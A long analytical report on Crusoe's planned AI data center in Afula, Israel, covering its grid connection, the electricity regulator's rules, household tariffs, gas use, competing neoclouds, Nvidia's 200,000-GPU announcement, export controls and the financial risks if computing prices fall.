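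Disconnection worries tenants more, because Crusoe's costs continue even when its processors are off. The June draft, as Greenpeace Israel describes it, discussed supply cuts for up to 200 hours a year. During a cut, customers would keep power equal to 60% of either their connection size or their actual peak demand. If Crusoe had to switch off 40% of its 12,000 processors for 200 hours, it would lose 960,000 GPU-hours, or less than 1% of the year's total. Those hours would be worth less than $7 million at the break-even price of about $7 each. A customer training a model could pause and resume, but one answering users' questions in real time would need the backup generators. The October draft may have changed these numbers.

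### Which megawatts in Afula have a connection?

Nobody outside the companies and the grid authorities can be certain whether the grid can supply the site or who pays for it. The main evidence is a web page from around 2024 on which the developer, Europe Israel, describes an approved 64 MVA connection. No public document from Noga or the Electricity Authority confirms the connection.

The first 40 megawatts likely have an approved grid connection, though the evidence is indirect. Crusoe signed the lease in April 2026, before the freeze, and a tenant planning to buy $1.75 billion of processors would presumably have asked to see the connection permit before signing.

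The second 40 megawatts are much less certain, because they need a bigger connection. The table is based on the assumptions that Crusoe's megawatts are for computers alone, that the PUE is between 1.1 and 1.3, and that Anan really has 64 MVA.

| Computers in Afula | Connection needed | Beyond 64 MVA | Guarantee for the extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MW (April lease) | 46–55 MVA | none | none |
| 80 MW (with the June extension) | 93–109 MVA | 29–45 MVA | NIS 58–90 million |
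| 100 MW (Anan's full plan) | 116–137 MVA | 52–73 MVA | NIS 104–146 million |

Anan appears on Noga's list of applicants, but Globes gives no site, size or status for the company's application. Globes reports that the list leaked from Noga's website, while Hilai (2026) wrote in Hebrew, in *IKEA, BIG and Rami Levy want in too*, that Noga had published it there. Of the 100 requests on the list, Noga had examined 22 and sent the findings to the developers, and the other 78 were still in preparation. Afula is not among the roughly 20 sites that Ynet News names.

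The entry could be a request for a bigger connection in Afula. The June extension became public during the six-week rush, so the timing would fit. But Anan was reportedly also buying land for another 300 megawatts elsewhere, and the application may be for one of those sites. If Noga had not approved the extra capacity for Afula by 20 July, Anan will probably have to get it under the new rules.

Anan's chances of getting a share of the new export quota would be fairly good. The whole site would stay well below the 200 MVA cap, and the expansion to 80 megawatts would take only 3% to 5% of the quota. Anan also has land, a signed tenant and backing from a bank's investment arm, which many applicants lack. Afula is outside the crowded center of the country, though the Authority hasn't settled how it will divide the quota between regions. The guarantee of NIS 58 million to NIS 90 million would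 be a significant expense for Anan, but it is less than half of what BGA's stake would have cost.

Existing approvals carry some risk too. The Authority promised that the freeze would not affect connections Noga had already committed to. But according to Globes, the Authority's July circular also announced a special hearing on commitments that don't meet the new criteria, which include developers' financial strength. A 2024 approval for a project with no tenant yet might have looked weak at such a hearing, but Crusoe's lease should make it easier to defend.

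Anan can't avoid the queue by building a private power station, because current rules don't allow a data center to operate without a connection to the national grid. Solar panels would not help much in any case. A megawatt of panels takes up about 10 dunams and produces roughly a fifth of its maximum output on average, so Crusoe's 40 megawatts would need some 2,000 dunams of panels, plus batteries for the night, and the lot that Melul bought is 25 dunams.

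### Will the lines and power stations be ready?

An approved connection still has to be built. Even a data center of 30 to 50 megawatts can require a separate substation, which takes three to five years to build, according to a Ynet report that IsraelInfo cites. Afula has an overhead line nearby, but no one has reported whether Anan has a substation or has started building one. If work began only after the April lease, it might finish between 2029 and 2031. The site could open in 2027 only if Anan started years earlier or doesn't need a new substation.

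The rest of the grid is behind schedule as well. The Israel Electric Corporation spent NIS 5.3 billion on it in 2024 and NIS 5.5 billion in 2025, only slightly less than the planned average of NIS 5.8 billion a year, but the Electricity Authority admits that 80% of grid projects are late. Globes' *Nvidia exposes strains on Israel's electricity grid* (2026) attributes the delays to planning difficulties and objections from people living near the proposed lines. In early December the government removed one obstacle by deciding which projects could use a 50-kilometer allocation for underground lines, which cost several times as much as overhead ones.

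The delays partly reflect short planning horizons. The State Comptroller of Israel (2024) found that most developed countries plan their electricity systems 10 to 20 years ahead, while Israel had only recently extended its horizon from five years to eight. Power stations and major lines can take 5 to 12 years to complete, compared with two to four years for a data center, so an eight-year plan may end before a power station or line is finished.

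New power stations will come too late for Crusoe's first years in Afula. The government wants 13 more gas-fired stations by 2040, and six have financing. The first of the six, Kesem, will start supplying electricity in 2029, and three have not yet signed gas contracts. Population growth, economic growth and electric cars will nearly double summer peak demand by 2040, not counting the 200,000 processors that Nvidia's partners will switch on.

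More solar farms would help during the day, but Israel may miss its target of 30% renewable electricity by 2030, largely because the grid can't carry the power from outlying areas to the center of the country. A data center in the north could use some of that power locally, but it would still depend on gas at night.

In an ordinary week, Noga can still supply 40 megawatts to Afula. This is harder on hot summer evenings, when air conditioners are running and solar output has fallen. The disconnection rule would apply then, and it is the main reason the Authority can approve new data centers before the new stations open.

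### Will households pay for the grid?

Globes expects household electricity rates to rise. Data centers have no electricity rate of their own, so the cost of extra lines goes into the general tariff that everyone pays. That tariff also covers "availability tariffs", which are payments guaranteed to power stations to encourage companies to build them quickly. The Electricity Authority, however, does not currently expect its plan to raise household rates, IsraelInfo reported.

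The disagreement depends largely on how fully data centers use their connections. Customers pay for the grid mainly through the price of each kilowatt-hour, although much of its cost depends on the capacity they reserve. A data center that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 20 pays a fifth as much toward the grid as one that uses all 100, but Noga has to keep the same capacity available for both, so other customers cover the difference. Greenpeace Israel says the Authority itself identified this flaw.

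A busy data center could have the opposite effect. It buys electricity all night, when the lines have spare capacity, and so helps cover costs that households would otherwise bear alone. If Crusoe keeps its processors working and cuts consumption at the peak, the Afula site could pay its share or more. The risk to households comes from half-empty sites and from new stations needed only because of data centers.

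Greenpeace Israel wants large customers to pay for the capacity they reserve, with an extra charge if they leave it unused. The June draft included a fee for holding a place on the grid but left the charge for unused capacity to a later stage. Greenpeace also complained that the Authority had not published an analysis showing that developers would bear the costs. Without that analysis, outsiders can't check the Authority's forecast for household rates.

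The cost to each household would be small. A 1.5% tariff increase in January 2026 added NIS 5.9 to a typical household's monthly bill, according to Ynet News' *Starting January*, so each 1% costs a household about NIS 4 a month. These figures imply a typical monthly bill of just under NIS 400. The Authority has compared one large data center to 40,000 households. At NIS 0.50 to NIS 0.65 per kilowatt-hour, 40,000 households with that bill use about as much electricity as a data center drawing 33 to 43 megawatts, which is about the size of Crusoe's first lease of 40 megawatts.

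### Yariv's request for cheaper electricity

Yariv told Globes that if the state gave companies that export computing a favorable electricity price in dollars, it would get the money back through taxes.

A weaker dollar makes electricity more expensive for Crusoe, which earns mostly dollars and pays for power in shekels, directly or through Anan. At NIS 0.46 per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for the first 40 megawatts, with cooling at a PUE of 1.3, would have cost about $64 million at the November 2025 exchange rate and $73 million at the late May 2026 rate. Ynet News reports that the household tariff follows the dollar as well as consumer prices. If the tariff for large customers works the same way, a weaker dollar should eventually lower their price in shekels, offsetting some of the increase. Crusoe could protect itself by buying shekels in advance, as other exporters do.

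The tax argument is harder to accept. A 25% discount on the estimated $70 million bill would cost the state $17.5 million a year. With corporate tax at 23%, recovering that amount would take about $76 million of taxable profit, which is more than Anan's estimated rent. Most of the profit would have to come from Crusoe and be reported in Israel. That could happen if GPU prices stay high, but at the break-even price there would be little profit to tax. Income tax from the site's few employees would add little.

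Crusoe signed its leases in Israel without a discount, which weakens the case for offering one to attract it. The state could still decide that the discount is worthwhile if Crusoe would otherwise build elsewhere.

### Exporting gas as computing

Lobby 99, an Israeli public interest group, objects to exported computing for a different reason. Israel restricts natural gas exports to keep enough for its own use. Burning that gas in a power station to run a data center for foreign customers in effect exports it anyway, and the pollution stays in Israel. Globes reports that government officials share the concern.

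The Afula site alone would use little of Israel's gas. Crusoe's first 40 megawatts, with cooling, would need around 70 million cubic meters a year if efficient gas-fired stations supplied all the electricity. That is about half a percent of the roughly 14 billion cubic meters Israel burns annually.

Data centers across Israel could together need about 2.6 billion cubic meters of gas a year if Noga connects the 1,500 megawatts it has approved and the 1,300 MVA in the draft rules, and the centers use two-thirds of that capacity. That is nearly a fifth of the country's current gas consumption. The Dayan Committee, which reviewed Israel's gas policy, estimated that the country has about 20 years before it must import expensive gas, unless someone finds more. The extra demand could shorten that by about three years, assuming that other consumption stays flat and the committee hadn't already counted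 the data centers.

Lobby 99's comparison is fair about the gas, but computing brings in more money than exporting gas does. Exporting the gas for Crusoe's first 40 megawatts might earn $20 million a year. Crusoe would pay about $130 million a year in rent and electricity in Israel, though part of that would go toward the gas and to Anan's foreign owners. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much Israel will have to pay for imported gas later and on the harm from burning gas now.

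The environment ministry estimates that additional power station emissions would cause about NIS 2 billion in damage a year, and backup generators more than NIS 1 billion, according to IsraelInfo. IsraelInfo doesn't specify how many data centers the estimates cover. If they cover both the approved capacity and the new quotas, Crusoe's first 40 megawatts would account for NIS 33 million to NIS 39 million of the power station damage a year. If they cover only the new quotas, the figure would be about twice that. By comparison, the site's electricity would cost about NIS 210 million a year.

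The generator estimate is surprisingly high, since backup generators normally run only for tests and power cuts. The ministry may be assuming that data centers will switch to diesel whenever the grid disconnects them. Greenpeace Israel warned about this and wants the Authority not to count switching to diesel as reducing demand. In Afula, it would mean running some 20 large generators on the edge of the city on the hottest days of the year. Crusoe could avoid most of this diesel use by installing batteries or postponing work that isn't urgent, but the batteries would cost money, and its customers would have to agree to wait.

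## Who will use the computing, and how large is Afula beside the rest?

Crusoe has not named a customer for Afula. By the end of June 2026 it had leased 147.6 megawatts in Israel, more than three times the size of its first lease there.

### Crusoe's other leases

Mega DC is providing two more sites, one in the Idan HaNegev industrial park near Rahat and one in Haifa, where its partner is the real estate company Gav-Yam. Globes took the delivery dates from Mega DC's own report.

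| Site | Landlord | Capacity | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afula, April lease | Anan | 40 MW | not public |
| Probably Afula, June extension | Anan | 40 MW | not public |
| Idan HaNegev | Mega DC | 57.6 MW | half in late 2027, half in early 2028 |
| Haifa | Mega DC and Gav-Yam | 10 MW | second quarter of 2027 |

Crusoe may first run processors in Israel at Haifa, which will probably open before Afula. Haifa would hold only about 3,000 processors at the density the press expects in Afula.

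The number of sites in Crusoe's additional leases also supports Afula as the location of Anan's second 40 megawatts. Globes reports three sites, and two of them are Mega DC's, so Anan should be providing all 40 megawatts at one site. The 32 megawatts it plans at Tzora would not be enough. On new land, Anan would have to get a grid connection and finish a building within the two years that Globes expects.

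Globes puts Crusoe's total investment in Israel at $10 billion over 10 to 15 years, most of it for at least 45,000 Vera Rubin processors. Scaling up the April estimate for Afula to 147.6 megawatts gives about $11.3 billion over ten years, which is close to the Globes figure. But $10 billion looks too low for 15 years, because rent and electricity would add about $2.4 billion for the last five years and Crusoe would almost certainly have to replace the processors by then.

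Yariv told Globes that Crusoe wants Israel to become one of its biggest markets. The Israeli leases are only about 3% of the nearly five gigawatts that Crusoe had under contract in June, but most of that total is in campuses it builds for other companies. The goal is realistic for its cloud business, since Crusoe has leased more than twice as much capacity in Israel as in Iceland and Norway together.

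### Nebius, SDS AI and Highrise AI

Israel's data centers had a total capacity of about 200 megawatts before Nebius and Crusoe arrived, Globes reports. Crusoe's 80 megawatts from Anan would add 40% to that.

Nebius started earlier, signing in May 2025 for 8 megawatts at Mega DC's data center in Modi'in, which opened that September, CTech reported. A month later Nebius (2025) announced a cloud service in Israel with 4,000 Blackwell GPUs. At about 2 kilowatts each, the GPUs would need about 8 megawatts, so they are probably in Modi'in.

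The 80-megawatt contract with Mega Or covers 22 megawatts at Masmiyya and 58 at Beit Shemesh. Mega Or promised Masmiyya and the first part of Beit Shemesh for the third quarter of 2026, and the rest by early 2027, so some of that capacity may already be running. In November 2026 Nebius used an option to lease 67 megawatts more, according to Globes.

In June, Globes expected Crusoe to overtake Nebius, which then had an estimated 120 megawatts. The Jerusalem Post reports that Nebius was ahead again by the end of November, with more than 200 megawatts under contract. The three Mega Or deals add up to 155 megawatts, so at least 45 megawatts must come from other agreements.

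SDS AI, owned by the businessman Yossi Sheinfeld, has the largest plans. It runs a data center in Modi'in that serves Microsoft and Google, and another in Beit Yehoshua, developed with the Israeli company Vast Data, that has 4,000 Blackwell processors. It plans to add 30,240 Rubin GPUs in 2027 and to reach 100,000 GPUs by 2029. The 30,240 GPUs would fill exactly 420 racks of 72, which suggests that SDS has at least designed a specific system.

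It is less clear where SDS will put the 420 racks, which would need roughly 80 to 97 megawatts before cooling. SDS has asked Noga for connections of 180 to 875 megawatts at each of four sites, but Globes cites an estimate that only one or two of the projects will be built. The connection freeze has delayed any project that Noga hadn't already approved.

Highrise AI, a Canadian company that builds data centers for Bitcoin mining and graphics processing, plans to enter Israel with the local infrastructure company Kardan. The Jerusalem Post does not give the project's capacity, number of processors or opening date.

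### What Nvidia announced in November

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that Crusoe, Nebius, SDS AI and Highrise AI would deploy more than 200,000 of its GPUs in Israel in phases through 2030. The GPUs would go into data centers that train and run AI models, which Nvidia calls "AI factories". Gilad reported in the Hebrew edition of Globes that the companies made these agreements without government involvement.

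Nvidia didn't disclose the cost, but Xinhua's *NVIDIA unveils major AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) cites media estimates of $20 billion to $30 billion. Globes' estimate that the 200,000 processors include tens of thousands of CPUs is probably wrong, because Nvidia counts more than 200,000 GPUs and lists the CPUs separately.

Nvidia describes the buildout as already underway, which is true of only a small part of it.

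| Company | GPUs known to be running | Data center space | Announced GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 4,000 | more than 200 MW contracted | tens of thousands |
| SDS AI | 4,000 | builds its own | 30,240 more in 2027, 100,000 in total by 2029 |
| Crusoe | none | 147.6 MW contracted | at least 45,000 |
| Highrise AI | none | no contract known | no number given |

The 8,000 GPUs in the second column are about 4% of what Nvidia announced. Globes expects the plan to increase Israel's AI GPUs 20-fold, which implies about 10,000 today, so the table probably includes most of them. They would use about 20 megawatts, so most of Israel's earlier 200 megawatts must have powered ordinary cloud and business servers.

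Globes estimates 450 to 500 megawatts for all four companies, but Nebius and Crusoe already have about 350 under contract, and SDS will need at least another 250 if nearly all of its 100,000 GPUs are Rubins. Either the estimate is too low, or whoever made it expects the companies to install less than they have announced.

Crusoe's first 12,000 processors in Afula would be about 6% of the national total, and a second set of the same size would raise its share to 12%. These projects are small by international standards. The first eight buildings of the campus in Abilene, Texas, are planned for 1,200 megawatts, 30 times Crusoe's first lease and more than twice the Globes estimate for all four companies in Israel.

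### Can Crusoe get the chips?

According to Globes, Nvidia usually sells its chips two years ahead, and a buyer needs a close relationship with the company to get priority. Crusoe has one because Nvidia is one of its shareholders. In March, Crusoe (2026) announced that it aimed to install Vera Rubin systems in late 2026 and throughout 2027. That schedule would fit a late 2027 opening in Afula. If Anan finishes late, Crusoe can send the chips to another site, so a delay would hurt Anan's income more than Crusoe's supply.

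American export rules don't seem to limit shipments to Israel at present, though they nearly did in 2025. That January, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, extended its chip controls to many more countries, as described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Israel would have faced limits. In May, just before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. An earlier rule, from October 2023, required licenses for much of the Middle East but exempted Israel.

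The newer export rules mostly concern other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China and Macau. Crusoe is buying newer chips than these. The United Arab Emirates, which is building far larger data centers than Israel, got easier access to many American goods in July 2026, but only approved entities there can get AI chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS upgrades UAE export control status* (2026).

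Exporters still need a license to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, including Israel, if the chips are destined for a company headquartered in China or for its subsidiary, Quartz (2026) reports. Crusoe would have to consider this if a Chinese company wanted its own machines in Afula. The larger risk is that Washington could change the rules again before Crusoe has received all 45,000 processors.

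### Foreign companies or Israeli startups?

Crusoe has described its future customers in two ways. In June, Yariv told Globes that international companies would choose to process their cloud and AI work in Israel. In November, when Nvidia made its announcement, he spoke of helping Israeli startups, enterprises and researchers.

Crusoe can serve both, so the statements don't contradict each other. Nvidia's event was in Tel Aviv, where a speaker would naturally mention local users. Regulation and criticism may also explain the change in emphasis. The Electricity Authority's October draft reserves a separate quota for computing that serves Israel's own needs, and critics object to using Israeli gas for foreign customers.

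Local customers have some reasons to prefer Afula to a site abroad. Langerman (2026), in the Hebrew article *Nvidia and its partners will deploy more than 200,000 GPUs in Israel by 2030*, mentions the ability to train and run models without sending data out of the country. This would matter to customers such as hospitals and defense companies. For most other work, an Israeli startup can rent processors in Iceland or Texas just as well.

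Crusoe's problem is how much computing it has to sell. At the break-even price of about $7 per GPU-hour, with 80% of the hours rented out, it needs about $590 million a year in revenue from its first 12,000 processors in Afula. It needs about $2.2 billion a year from all 45,000 in Israel, as much as it projected for the whole company in 2026.

The best-documented Israeli customer is much smaller. The state chose Nebius to build a national supercomputer, which will give companies and researchers access to 1,000 Blackwell GPUs over the coming years, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026). Crusoe would need 12 customers of that size to fill its first lease and 45 to fill all its Israeli sites. The national supercomputer will also compete with Crusoe, because the state offers its computing below market price.

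Government demand could grow. The site that published Langerman's article has also reported on a national AI plan for 300,000 GPUs. It is unclear from that number whether the state would pay for the GPUs or only count those that private companies install.

Israeli startups and researchers alone are unlikely to fill Crusoe's sites, so it will probably need large foreign customers, or multinationals with research centers in Israel. One such customer might be enough, since Jane Street's contract averages about $2.6 billion a year, more than Crusoe needs from all its Israeli processors. But a customer that large can choose among many countries, so Crusoe would have to persuade it to accept Israel's electricity prices and the risk of war.

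SDS AI is looking for the same kind of customer. It told The Jerusalem Post that global AI companies would be able to train their next models in its Israeli data centers. If SDS fills its sites first, that will show that foreign companies are willing to use data centers in Israel. If it doesn't, the two companies may cut prices to win the same few contracts.

### Is there enough demand?

A Crusoe executive claimed in a CTech headline that "Every GPU arriving by 2028 is already sold". If the executive meant that customers had already reserved all of Crusoe's future processors, Afula has customers whom Crusoe hasn't named. But the remark could also mean that Nvidia has sold its output to companies like Crusoe, which still have to find customers.

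The leases are better evidence, because they commit companies to spending money. Crusoe doubled its agreement with Anan within about two months, and Nebius took up a 67-megawatt option that it could have let lapse. At Masmiyya, Nebius has leased half the planned capacity, and Google has taken part of the rest. Rising GPU rental prices in late 2026 also suggest computing is still scarce.

Nvidia's announcement is limited evidence of demand, because Nvidia has committed to supplying processors and gets paid for them whether or not anyone rents them. It also helps finance the buyers. Besides its stake in Crusoe, it agreed in March 2026 to invest $2 billion in Nebius, IT-Online reported. Nvidia renting data center space in Israel for its own work would be stronger evidence, and CTech reported that the company was discussing a 64-megawatt site at Mevo Carmel with Mega Or.

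In April, Globes asked whether the rush had gone too far, since developers were starting many data centers before finding a first customer. It listed four energy and infrastructure companies planning a total of 480 megawatts, plus Mega DC's site in Hadera with access to about 340, and named no tenant for any of them. Crusoe and Nebius have since leased about 175 megawatts more. This has improved the landlords' position, but much of the uncertainty has only moved to the neoclouds, which now have to find users for the space they rented.

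Globes also noted that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were growing more slowly in Israel than in the United States and the UAE. These companies can afford long leases and have enough work of their own to use the capacity, so their caution is a bad sign, though they haven't necessarily stopped expanding in Israel. Google's 19-megawatt deal with Mega Or includes options for another 50, and Microsoft might rent from a neocloud in Israel, as it already does from Nebius elsewhere. Still, Crusoe can't count on Google, which Collins named among the customers Crusoe failed to win for its Wyoming campus.

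If Israel had too many data centers, rents would fall, and Crusoe could get better terms when its leases ended. The connection freeze makes this less likely, because few new developers can get power. A surplus of processors, however, would hurt Crusoe immediately. Customers can send most AI work abroad, so even a surplus of GPUs in Texas would lower the price of computing in Afula.

The leases and rental prices are good evidence that Crusoe could fill 40 megawatts if Afula were open today. They are much weaker evidence that the four companies can find customers for more than 200,000 GPUs by 2030. At Afula's break-even price, those customers would have to spend almost $10 billion a year.

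### Who loses if computing prices fall?

Crusoe would lose first, because it owns the processors and owes a fixed rent. With 80% of the hours rented out, its first 40 megawatts would be in one of three positions:

| Price per GPU-hour | What Crusoe can pay from the site's income |
|---|---|
| Above about $7.00 | Rent, electricity and the full cost of the processors |
| $1.55 to $7.00 | Rent and electricity, but only part of the cost of the processors |
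| Below $1.55 | Not even rent and electricity |

At $3 an hour, for example, the site would bring in about $250 million a year. After paying $130 million for rent and electricity, Crusoe would have $120 million left to put toward processor payments of about $460 million. It would have to find the other $340 million elsewhere in the company. Even a long fixed-price contract would protect Crusoe only as long as the customer could pay.

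Anan is safer, because prices could fall more than three quarters below the break-even level before the machines stopped earning enough to cover the rent Crusoe owes Anan. Even if Crusoe went bankrupt, its creditors would probably want to keep the processors running, which would require Anan's building.

This protection begins only once the processors are in Afula, and Anan has to borrow and build before then. If prices collapsed in 2027, before Crusoe had installed anything, Crusoe might try to delay or renegotiate the lease. The outcome would depend on which company signed it. Nebius signed its 80-megawatt contract with Mega Or through a subsidiary, as large companies often do to limit their losses. If a Crusoe subsidiary signed for Afula without a guarantee from the parent company, Anan might be able to sue only a company with few assets. Neither Anan nor Crusoe has disclosed the tenant's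 legal name or any guarantee.

Anan could look for a new tenant, but a fall in GPU prices would hurt the other neoclouds too, so Anan would probably have to accept a lower rent. Its owners, including its newest investor, Leumi Partners, would take the first loss. The banks would lose money only if the rent no longer covered the loan payments and the building sold for less than the debt. A bank that had lent most of the construction cost would have little protection against such a loss, especially if its main security was Crusoe's ten years of rent.
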